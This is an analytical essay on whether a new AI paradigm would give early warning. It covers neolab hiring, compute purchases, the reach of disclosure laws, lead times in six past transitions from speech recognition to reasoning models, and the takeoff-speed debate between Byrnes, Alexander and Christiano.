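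Kahn found in Britain's company register that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up Ineffable in November 2025. Silver became a director only in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. Until then, this earliest public trace of the company was almost useless as an early sign, because Ineffable was one new company among thousands and nothing in the register connected it to Silver.

A researcher's move is more informative when it departs from their earlier views. In July 2026 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own lab. He wants to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). But Sutton has argued for learning from experience for decades, so he was likely to pursue it whatever the latest results showed. The same applies to Silver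 and LeCun.

Noam Shazeer is a better example because he co-wrote the transformer paper. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired him to study new architectures. Both he and OpenAI have benefited greatly from the transformer, so long-standing opposition to it doesn't explain their interest in alternatives. The hire is still only weak evidence, since a company that depends on one architecture has good reason to pay for research on others even if it expects them to fail.

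The number of people a laboratory hires may be a weak clue. SSI's president, Daniel Levy, wrote after the Nvidia deal that deep learning happens when a small team "operates a big computer". A company of 50 could therefore begin a very large experiment without hiring many more people. The mix of jobs might be a better clue. A group that starts recruiting engineers to run thousands of chips is probably moving from small experiments to large ones, though the large ones may still use an ordinary transformer.

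Counting each of these weak signs separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because all of them can come from a single event. A famous researcher's departure attracts investors, the money attracts other researchers, and the publicity leads to more papers. If six signs were independent and each multiplied the odds by 2.35, as Khanbayov and Kurban's flag does, they would raise a 1% chance to about 63%, but signs with a shared cause would raise it much less.

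### Discoveries that fit on eight chips

Computing purchases probably do not reveal the discovery of a new paradigm, even though training requires chips and electricity. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how much computing power researchers had used to develop innovations in the text-training stage of AI models. He catalogued 36 that were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, then added up the computing power for the experiments in each original paper.

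About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half could also have been developed on a single standard server with eight H100 chips. A quarter used almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and did not require training a complete model. Some of those still needed many chips for a short time.

The experiments in the transformer paper, including unsuccessful variants, took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older P100 chips. The table shows how long Barnett's totals would take on eight H100s if each performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

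| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0×10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6×10²⁰ | 2 days |
| RoPE | 2021 | 9.6×10¹⁹ | 8 hours |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory | 2023 | 1.9×10²¹ | 1 week |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts | 2024 | 1.2×10²³ | 14 months |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9×10²³ | 4 years |

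At $2.50 per chip-hour, repeating all the transformer experiments would cost about $70. That project would not have stood out in any list of chip purchases, and neither would many current experiments, including those in the NanoGPT Slowrun contest.

Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that used almost none. If that continues, the median compute for these innovations will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, on hardware equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s. This would still cost less than $2 million, which a startup with a modest seed round could afford.

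The catalogue leaves out failed experiments that the researchers never published, so the true totals are higher. It could also overstate how much compute a discovery requires, because researchers with plenty of chips may use more than they need. DeepSeek's innovations may have taken a lot of compute partly because DeepSeek had enough chips for large experiments. The catalogue also contains only successes, and nearly all of them improved the transformer. The transformer is the only example of a new architecture that replaced the old one, and a single example can't establish how much compute such discoveries usually take.

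### Buying enough chips for a large test

Barnett also warns that it may take far more compute to show that an innovation works at scale than to run the original experiments. This later stage is more likely to leave public evidence, at least when the challenger is a startup that has to raise the money.

SSI's deal with Nvidia fits that pattern. SSI announced in July 2026 that Nvidia's investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, as Dina reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). It added, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." A purchase with such a statement is better evidence than a purchase alone, because it suggests small experiments had produced something the company thought was worth the expense.

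But outsiders cannot check that judgement. SSI has not said what the research is or how much compute it started with, so nobody outside can calculate what ten times as much would be. Nvidia's support is weaker evidence because Nvidia is also a supplier, and Globes expects SSI to return much of the investment by buying its processors. Both companies would therefore have had a reason to make the deal even if Nvidia thought the research was unlikely to succeed.

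Other neolabs have announced similar agreements. In June 2026 Ineffable chose Google Cloud to provide Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Thinking Machines has partnered with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of computing equipment, although FutureSearch expects it to have only about 0.7 gigawatts by the end of 2028. FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI is 0.25 gigawatts.

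Even 0.25 gigawatts could run about 180,000 H100s, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each, including cooling and other equipment. At the same speed as before, these would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days, and Vera Rubin chips would be faster. A company with that much power could seriously test its approach. If it rented the chips, though, outsiders might not notice the test begin, because a cloud provider's data centre looks the same whichever customer is using it.

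The type of chip also reveals little. OpenAI and SSI both plan to use Vera Rubin chips, which can train transformers and many other kinds of neural network. A purchase would reveal more if a developer ordered large numbers of chips that suited its own approach but ran transformers badly.

Even a very large test could go unnoticed inside a large company. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend well over $100 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $175 million at $2.50 per H100-hour, or less than 0.2% of $100 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates how much computing power the leading developers rent or use, but a company's total does not show how it divides its chips among projects. Purchases therefore reveal a startup's move to large scale much more clearly than a similar move within Google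 or OpenAI.

### Whom the disclosure laws reach

Governments could require companies to disclose information that can't be learned from their purchases. But the main American laws would reveal little about a small challenger, because their strictest requirements depend on a company's revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

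SSI has raised enough to pay for dozens of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it has no revenue, so the strictest duties would not apply to it. Ineffable could afford several such runs and has no product to sell yet. Flapping Airplanes could pay for one if it spent nearly all the funding it has announced.

SB 53 imposes lighter duties on smaller developers that pass the compute threshold. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and comply with whistleblower protections. But a company that hasn't released a model doesn't have to publish a report, and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. State officials might therefore learn about a challenger from an incident report while investors and the public do not.

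The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Later amendments replaced the spending test with the revenue test. The original rule could have covered SSI once it began training at scale, but not during its earlier small experiments.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. A training run of that size costs about $17 million, which every laboratory in the funding table can afford. But the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that stays in the laboratory can go unreported. Crossing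 the threshold will also become less unusual. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

The legal definitions also fit the leading paradigm better than some challengers. California defines a foundation model partly as one trained on "a broad data set". A company could argue that a system trained without human data, like the one Silver wants, falls outside this definition. The European Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models partly by their ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. A system that learned to plan and act without doing either might not meet that description, however much compute its developers had used.

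## How much notice past transitions gave

Six past transitions give some idea of how far in advance signs appear: deep networks in speech recognition, deep networks in image recognition, neural translation, the transformer, diffusion models and reasoning models. Most of these changed one field rather than AI as a whole, so "overtaking" here means beating the established method in that field.

Three dates make the cases comparable. The *first convincing result* is the first publication in which the new approach matched or beat good established systems, usually on a small test. The *clear win* is when the new approach beat the best established systems on a test that specialists already used to compare methods. *General adoption* is when most leading systems, or a product with a very large number of users, had switched to it. The lead time runs from the first convincing result to the clear win.

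### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

For about 30 years, speech recognisers had used a hidden Markov model to track the order of sounds and a Gaussian mixture model to judge how well each short slice of audio fitted each sound. In December 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a neural network of several layers (*Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*). They tested it on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences with 24 speakers in its core test. The network's error rate on individual speech sounds was 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier system.

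That was a modest gain on a small test, and researchers using the established method made a similar gain at about the same time. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) also cautions that improvements on TIMIT do not always carry over to larger vocabularies.

Li Deng of Microsoft was one of the doubters. In the slides for *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning*, Google speech researcher Vanhoucke (2013) recalls that Deng reviewed the 2009 paper, did not believe a word of it and asked for tables of which sounds the network confused. The talk was lighthearted and given years later, but *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) supports part of the story, reporting that Microsoft did analyse the errors. The network had only slightly outscored a rival system that Deng had helped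 develop, but the two made very different mistakes, which persuaded Microsoft to study the networks further.

The results then improved quickly. In *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues (2010) reduced the TIMIT error to 20.5%. Researchers next trained a deep network and a strong conventional system on 24 hours of noisy voice searches from Microsoft's Bing. On a separate set of searches, the deep network got 30.4% of sentences wrong and the conventional system 36.2%. In August 2011, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported a clear win on Switchboard, a standard test of recorded phone calls, where a deep network reduced the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. Conventional systems could match that only if they were trained on nearly seven times as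 much speech and adjusted to each speaker over several rounds.

In late 2009 an observer could reasonably have called the approach interesting but unproven. The voice-search result was much better evidence, because gains on TIMIT often shrank on harder, more realistic tasks, but the network removed about 6% of the errors on TIMIT and 16% on voice search. Few people were in a position to notice early. Three students from Toronto worked as interns at Microsoft, IBM and Google in the summers of 2010 and 2011, so these companies saw the method work on their own data. Knies (2012) says in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* that Dong Yu presented the voice-search work at Microsoft's Asian laboratory in October 2010, which led to the Switchboard project. Some people at Microsoft therefore had ten months' notice of a result that surprised many outsiders.

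In June 2012, Microsoft put a deep network into a commercial service for searching audio and video. That August, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012) announced that people speaking to phones running the latest version of Android were probably talking to a neural network. Other products took longer. Google's voicemail transcription had used Gaussian mixtures since 2009, and *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015) describes its switch to LSTMs only in August 2015.

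Even people who noticed the early sign could easily have bet on the wrong part of the system. The 2009 team first trained its network to model the audio without labels, using a method called a deep belief network, and many people credited the success to that step. By 2013 researchers had found the step unnecessary when they had plenty of labelled speech.

### Image recognition, 2011 to 2013

Before 2012, most image-recognition systems relied on features that people had designed, such as numerical summaries of edges and textures, and a relatively simple program learned to sort images by those features. In August 2011, a Swiss team entered deep networks in a traffic-sign recognition contest in San Jose. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), by the team's leader, Jürgen Schmidhuber, reports that the networks made half as many errors as people and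 a sixth as many as the best system without a neural network.

That margin was large, but the task was narrow, and an earlier online round had been much closer. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), also by Schmidhuber, gives the team's error rate in that round as 1.02%, against 1.03% for a rival neural network. In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, reported new records on many common image benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks used small pictures, such as handwritten digits, and many vision researchers regarded them as toy problems.

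The test that mattered to them was ImageNet, an annual contest in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. The best error rates those years were 28.2% and 25.8%. In October 2012 the only deep-learning entry, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 16.4% using only the contest's training images. The runner-up's was 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner. The winning entry averaged the predictions of five similar networks, but one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%.

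Anyone who followed only ImageNet would have had no warning, because the new method won the first time it was entered. People who followed the smaller contests had 14 months' notice. The established method's lack of progress gave no advance warning either, because its 2012 scores came out at the same time as the new method's.

Some computer-vision researchers doubted neural networks both before and after their ImageNet win. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* recalls, in the prologue to a later edition, that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Even after the win, researchers wondered whether other groups could reproduce the result and whether the method could also locate objects within a picture.

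In early 2012, an open-minded observer could have said that deep networks were winning on small images and that nobody knew how well they would do on a million photographs. One network of this kind trained in five or six days on two video-game graphics cards, so a vision laboratory that noticed the traffic-sign result could have tested the question in a few weeks instead of relying on a difficult forecast.

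Adoption followed quickly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Object detection changed more slowly, and the 2013 winner still relied on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to adjust the scores.

### Neural translation, 2014 to 2016

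Until 2016, most online translation services used phrase-based systems. These divide a sentence into short phrases, look up possible translations in a large table and choose a fluent combination. In September 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google showed that LSTMs could translate whole sentences without such a table. One LSTM turned an English sentence into a list of numbers, and another wrote a French sentence from it. Five of these pairs combined scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. An ordinary phrase-based system scored 33.3 on the same test, and the best existing system scored 37.0.

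The strongest doubts came from researchers who were developing the method. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues warned the same month that neural translation became much worse as sentences grew longer or contained more unfamiliar words. That September, Cho, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Yoshua Bengio published a remedy for the problem with long sentences, called attention, which let the model draw on every word of the original as it wrote the translation. In August 2015 a team in Edinburgh greatly reduced the problem with unfamiliar words by splitting them into smaller pieces.

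These fixes were arguably a better sign than the original score. Critics had named two specific weaknesses, and within a year researchers had found a good remedy for each while keeping the basic approach. The papers were free online, so an outsider could follow all of this as easily as a Google employee.

In December 2015 a neural system from Stanford won a contest to translate talks from English to German. Neural systems won more broadly in August 2016 at WMT, the field's main annual competition. Among systems that used only the contest's own data, Edinburgh's neural ones were best or tied for best in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. Google moved Chinese-to-English translation to a neural system that September. In November it switched eight language pairs, which covered more than a third of all requests to Google Translate.

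Adoption came only three months after the clear win because Google had been building its system before the WMT results came out. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on neural machine translation at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, peaked much later, at 64 in 2019.

### The transformer, 2017 to 2019

The transformer kept the attention mechanism from neural translation and removed the recurrent network around it. Google researchers published the design in June 2017 and reported a BLEU score of 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above any earlier system. The first convincing result on that test was already a clear win, so anyone following only translation had no advance notice.

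For language tasks in general, transformers clearly won in October 2018 with BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words. BERT averaged about 82 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while a strong LSTM-based system averaged about 71. A year later, Google was using BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States, so late 2019 is a reasonable date for general adoption.

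Everything an observer needed to judge the transformer was public, including the code, but one careful experiment gave reason to doubt that it would overtake recurrent networks. In April 2018, another Google team added the transformer's training techniques to a recurrent network, which then beat the transformer on English-to-German and English-to-French translation. A reader could sensibly have concluded that much of the transformer's advantage came from better training and that the older design would catch up. The comparison was fair, but it covered only one task at one scale. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues later showed that the transformer's lead over the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, grows with compute.

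In June 2018, four months before BERT, OpenAI released the first GPT, a transformer trained on unlabelled books. After brief extra training for each task, it set records on nine of the 12 language tasks in the study. By then an observer had evidence that the design worked well on tasks other than translation, which was almost the only task the 2017 paper had tested.

### Diffusion models, 2020 to 2022

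In the late 2010s the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time, so it can start with pure noise and end with a picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the idea in March 2015, but their images were much worse than those later GANs produced.

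In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley used a diffusion model to produce small images about as good as those of the best GANs. Their model scored 3.17 on FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better). But it was more than a thousand times slower than a GAN, which was a good reason to doubt that anyone would use it in a product. That October, researchers at Stanford estimated that generating 50,000 tiny images on one graphics card took about 20 hours with Ho's model and less than a minute with a GAN.

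A Stanford team showed how to make diffusion models generate images 10 to 50 times faster. In May 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI reported that their diffusion model clearly beat the leading GAN on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet pictures, with an FID of 4.59 compared with 6.95. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download.

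A specialist in late 2020 could have concluded that diffusion models had caught up on quality and that speed, the remaining obstacle, was improving. Someone counting conference papers would have learned of the change much later. Khanbayov and Kurban found almost no papers on diffusion models before 2021, about 128 in 2022 and 757 in 2023. The surge therefore came after the clear win, and most of it after the public could use the products.

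### Reasoning models, 2023 to 2025

Reasoning models kept the transformer but changed how developers train it and how much computing it does before answering. In a study published in May 2023, OpenAI trained a separate model to check each line of a mathematical solution, generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one the checker rated highest. This solved 78% of a sample of difficult competition problems, compared with 72% for a checker that had learned only from whether final answers were right.

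In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*. According to its unnamed sources, some employees saw it as a possible breakthrough because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the ability didn't sound impressive because GPT-4 could already solve most such problems.

LeCun told people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*. He said that nearly every leading laboratory was trying to make language models plan, and that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt. That was a good reading of the evidence. The study and the press reports together suggested that OpenAI was working on reasoning, but only people inside the company could have known how well it worked or when it would appear.

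OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The full version solved 74% of problems on the first try in a demanding mathematics contest for American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, the company's leading general model at the time. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that matched o1 on the same contest. Google had already released an experimental reasoning model, and Anthropic and xAI released theirs in February.

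As with deep belief networks, the visible sign involved a technique that turned out to be optional. DeepSeek reported that it had tried judging individual reasoning steps, but the benefits did not justify the extra work. R1 learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. An observer who expected better step checking to lead to better reasoning would have correctly predicted the improvement but not the main method behind it.

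### The lead times compared

| Transition | First convincing result | Clear win | General adoption | Lead time (months) | From win to adoption (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Dec 2009 | Aug 2011 | Aug 2012 | 20 | 12 |
| Image recognition | Aug 2011 | Oct 2012 | Nov 2013 | 14 | 13 |
| Neural translation | Sept 2014 | Aug 2016 | Nov 2016 | 23 | 3 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Oct 2018 | Oct 2019 | 16 | 12 |
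| Diffusion models | June 2020 | May 2021 | Aug 2022 | 11 | 15 |
| Reasoning models | May 2023 | Sept 2024 | Jan 2025 | 16 | 4 |
| **Median** | | | | **16** | **12** |

The lead times range from 11 to 23 months. The time from first convincing result to adoption ranges from 20 to 32 months, with a median of 26.5. Several of the dates are matters of judgement, so the surprising regularity of these figures across such different technologies may be misleading. For example, if the transformer's translation record counts as its clear win, its lead time falls to zero and the median lead time falls to 15 months.

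Changing the end point can have a larger effect. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts five years from the transformer to ChatGPT. That is a fair measure of how long the public waited for a hugely popular product, but transformers had already beaten LSTMs on the main language tests four years before ChatGPT appeared. An investor who treated all five years as warning time would have missed the change in technology.

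### How the choice of first sign changes the answer

The amount of notice depends even more on the starting point. The next table measures to the same clear wins, but from two other signs. The first is an early result that used a recognisable form of the idea. The second is a later result on a larger or more realistic task, which would have convinced a more sceptical observer.

| Transition | Early form of the idea | Lead time | Later, stronger result | Lead time |
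|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Neural network recognises speech sounds, March 1989 | 22 years | Conference paper on voice search, May 2011 | 3 months |
| Image recognition | LeCun's network reads handwritten digits, 1989 | 23 years | Records on many image benchmarks, Feb 2012 | 8 months |
| Neural translation | Small neural translators, 1997 | 19 years | Stanford's contest win, Dec 2015 | 8 months |
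| Transformer | Attention, Sept 2014 | 4 years | First GPT, June 2018 | 4 months |
| Diffusion models | Original theory, March 2015 | 6 years | Better results on ImageNet pictures, Feb 2021 | 3 months |
| Reasoning models | Model that checks answers to school mathematics, Oct 2021 | 3 years | Extra computing per question beats a model 14 times larger, Aug 2024 | 1 month |
| **Median** | | **about 13 years** | | **3.5 months** |

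The median lead time is therefore about 13 years, 16 months or 3.5 months, depending on how much evidence the observer wants. This explains much of the disagreement about whether a given transition had shown signs for decades or came out of nowhere.

The early signs were also much less useful than their long lead times suggest. Neural networks had some success in speech recognition around 1990, but Deng and colleagues write that the networks could not significantly outperform the established method. In a 2012 announcement, Vanhoucke called what followed a "20-year dry-spell", so anyone who predicted in 1990 that neural networks would take over within two years would have been wrong. The 2009 result looked much like another promising start, and it was different mainly because faster chips and more recorded speech had become available. According to Vanhoucke's slides, Google's first experiment,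 in the summer of 2011, would have taken a year on an ordinary processor.

More convincing evidence generally left less time to act on it. A legislature that needs two years to act would have had to respond to the first convincing result or something even earlier, when a reasonable expert could still dismiss the evidence. An investor could usually have waited for the clear win and still had about a year before the technology was in general use, but only three or four months in translation and reasoning.

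### The challengers missing from the tables

All six challengers won, so the tables show how long successful challengers took after an early result, but not how often an early result leads to success. If three challengers with equally good early results failed for every one that won, someone who acted on all of them would have been right 25% of the time. With ten failures per winner, the figure would be 9%. Nobody has compiled a complete list of comparable losers, so the true figure is unknown.

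In May 2017, researchers at Facebook published a translation system built from convolutional networks. It beat Google's LSTM system on two standard tests and ran much faster. Five weeks later, the transformer beat both systems. An observer in May could have correctly predicted that the LSTM would soon lose its lead in translation, but wrongly picked convolutional networks to replace it. Capsule networks became another candidate for a new paradigm in October. They had striking results on small images, and their inventor, Hinton, was far more famous than the transformer's inventors.

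Image generation had other contenders too. In July 2018, two years before Ho's diffusion results, OpenAI produced convincing faces with a "flow" model called Glow. Flow models are mathematically attractive because they can calculate exactly how probable an image is, but they never replaced GANs. In speech, Vanhoucke's slides from June 2013 describe deep tensor networks, which multiply signals together inside the network, as a "very promising area of research". He also wrote that LSTMs and other recurrent networks were close to a comeback. Even a specialist at a leading laboratory had reason to take both seriously in 2013, but Google soon adopted LSTMs, while tensor networks remained a minor topic.

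Hindsight also affects which early results people remember. The May 2023 paper on step checking looks like a sign of o1 because o1 followed. At the time it was one of many papers on getting better answers from language models, and some of the others led nowhere. An observer without hindsight would have needed longer to pick out the right paper, so the first dates in the tables are somewhat too early.

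Another bias makes the lead times look too short, because among recent challengers only the fast ones have had time to win. The tables can include a challenger that won within 16 months of its first convincing result, but not yet one that had that result in 2023 and will win in 2031. The apparently fast rise of reasoning models is therefore poor evidence that transitions are getting faster.

The six cases are not independent. Hinton co-wrote central papers on speech and images, and Sutskever co-wrote central papers on images, translation and step checking. The transformer came out of translation research, and reasoning models are transformers. All six benefited from the same growth in data and graphics chip speed. The range of 11 to 23 months therefore comes from a few connected groups during one unusually productive period, and a challenger from a different background could easily fall outside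 that range.

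## Would the next transition give less notice?

The winners of those six transitions took 11 to 23 months to go from a first convincing result to a clear win. Some researchers expect the next challenger to move much faster, with no convincing results until it has almost won, while others expect years of visible progress.

### Why a brain-like learner might look useless until late

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, argues in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* that the next transition would give little notice. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a system that learns the way the brain does to do so instead.

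Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it must fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. People later used much the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple and that nobody has found it yet.

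The case for short notice is that a new paradigm might not learn by imitation, as language models do. Because language models copy patterns in human writing, even mediocre ones produced readable text, and outsiders could watch each version improve. A brain-like learner would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did at chess, and would have to work up to what people already know. Until then, language models would do almost every useful task better, and few investors or customers would have a reason to look at it. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do impressive intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the problems standing in the way of superintelligence.

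Byrnes's guess of 0 to 30 person-years refers to the work that would remain at that point. A company with 50 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about seven months. He thinks this stage would last two calendar years at most, and at the low end a single training run could take the system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. He also expects training to need less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. A thousandth would be about 2×10²² FLOP, far below the thresholds in American and European law, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford it.

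Barnett's catalogue shows that discoveries can take little compute. Byrnes makes the much stronger claim that the finished system would also need little, although every leading language model of recent years has needed a very large training run. His estimate rests largely on his own view of what the brain computes. He hasn't published all the details because he doesn't think the world is ready for such a system, so outsiders can't check much of his reasoning.

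Byrnes thinks the path to a new paradigm runs through researchers who publish small experiments openly, so there could be early signs. In 2025 he estimated that the paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away. But he expects the researchers' work to look like any other minor subfield until shortly before the paradigm arrives, so an observer could read the right paper and have no reason to single it out.

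In an interview in early 2026, he still expected the change from obscurity to superintelligence to take a year or two, or less. But he no longer predicted that language models would "plateau". He expected them to keep improving but stay weaker than people in some ways, above all at building on their own new ideas for months or years. He conceded that their current abilities would probably have surprised him. If language models keep taking over tasks he expected them to fail at, a brain-like learner will have fewer ways to stand out, which by his argument would shorten the notice further.

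### The large computers already exist

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects a quick transition because a leading laboratory that bet on a new method in 2030 could give it enormous amounts of compute almost at once. He doesn't expect laboratories to take that risk while language models still improve with scale. If the improvement stops, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try out alternatives they already have.

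He estimates when the next paradigm might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the usual mathematical form, if an era has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t/(T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. These forecasts depend on the choice of starting event, and each uses a single past interval. Still, the formula shows that someone who believes a new paradigm is necessary can't assume it is decades away.

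Existing computers would have saved less time in past transitions than Alexander's example suggests. The 2012 ImageNet winner needed only two gaming graphics cards, and a larger machine would not have solved the problems that held up neural translation. New designs also need new software, and immature software was one reason MiniMax gave up linear attention. Today's data centres would probably shorten the stage after a challenger has proved itself more than the stage before.

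Alexander also differs from Byrnes in that he thinks a new paradigm will most likely start at the capability level where language models stop and continue improving at the same rate. Anyone who tracked only general capability might then see no jump, even though the method had changed within months.

### The case for years of visible progress

Paul Christiano set out the opposing view in *Takeoff speeds*, an essay he wrote in 2018 while working at OpenAI. He argued that before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, someone usually builds a slightly worse one that is already useful. Its usefulness attracts money and people, who find most of the easy improvements early. A huge gain from a little more work should be rare, because somebody would already have made part of it.

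Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so if he is right, economic growth would be a very obvious warning sign. Byrnes expects no such growth before superintelligence.

Byrnes agrees that sudden breakthroughs are rare when the possible profits are large, but he lists ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a better-shaped baseball bat. These are weak counterexamples, because nobody was spending billions of dollars looking for them. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence that many capable people can miss a valuable result for a long time. When he wrote in 2025, mathematicians had failed to settle this conjecture about prime numbers for more than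 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize.

In 2020, the research group AI Impacts reported on its search for sudden jumps in nearly 40 measures of technological progress, such as the range of artillery, the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that clearly advanced a measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. About a third of the measures had at least one such jump. That share is an upper limit for technology in general, because the group deliberately looked for measures that seemed likely to contain jumps.

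The survey supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, but the size of a jump doesn't determine how much notice people get. Nuclear weapons, one of the ten large jumps it found, released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, yet physicists had known about fission for more than six years before the first test. The 2012 ImageNet jump was far smaller, but people who followed only ImageNet had no warning of it. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, then fell by 9.4 in 2012. That was about four years' progress in one, and the survey requires at least ten for even a moderate jump.

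### Mixing the new method with the old one

Critics replying to Byrnes's essay applied Christiano's reasoning to brain-like learners. One argued that researchers would get a crude version working first and combine it with language models, so the gains would show up gradually in products people already use. The crude version might need a thousand times as much compute as the brain. In that case, someone with a huge cluster would use the crude version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

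Another critic pointed out that evolution improves things in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that help individually, and engineers should benefit from each part as they copy it. A third reader replied that this doesn't follow. Evolution's intermediate designs all worked, but a partial copy of the finished design may not, just as a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

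Byrnes gave a similar answer. He believes the cortex does the essential work, and that AI developers already know about the brain's other useful tricks, such as learning from reward. In the 2026 interview he compared language models to aeroplanes and brain-like systems to rockets. A better heat shield is progress towards a rocket but doesn't improve an aeroplane. He also doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner. People ask what a puzzling remark means, and he thinks adding a habit of repeating such remarks would make them harder to understand.

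This last answer is the least convincing. DeepMind's original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, so imitation and reinforcement learning can be combined, even though AlphaGo's successors did better without human games. A brain-like method might be harder to build into language models than reinforcement learning was, but the developers of the leading systems would have strong reasons to try.

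Both sides use the game of Go as evidence. In one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best in about 25 hours. But computer Go took many years to cover the same range. The first critic estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. If developers had to wait for training compute to grow at its recent rate of 4.1-fold a year, the increase would take two and a half to four years. If they could use an existing data centre, they might not have to wait at all.

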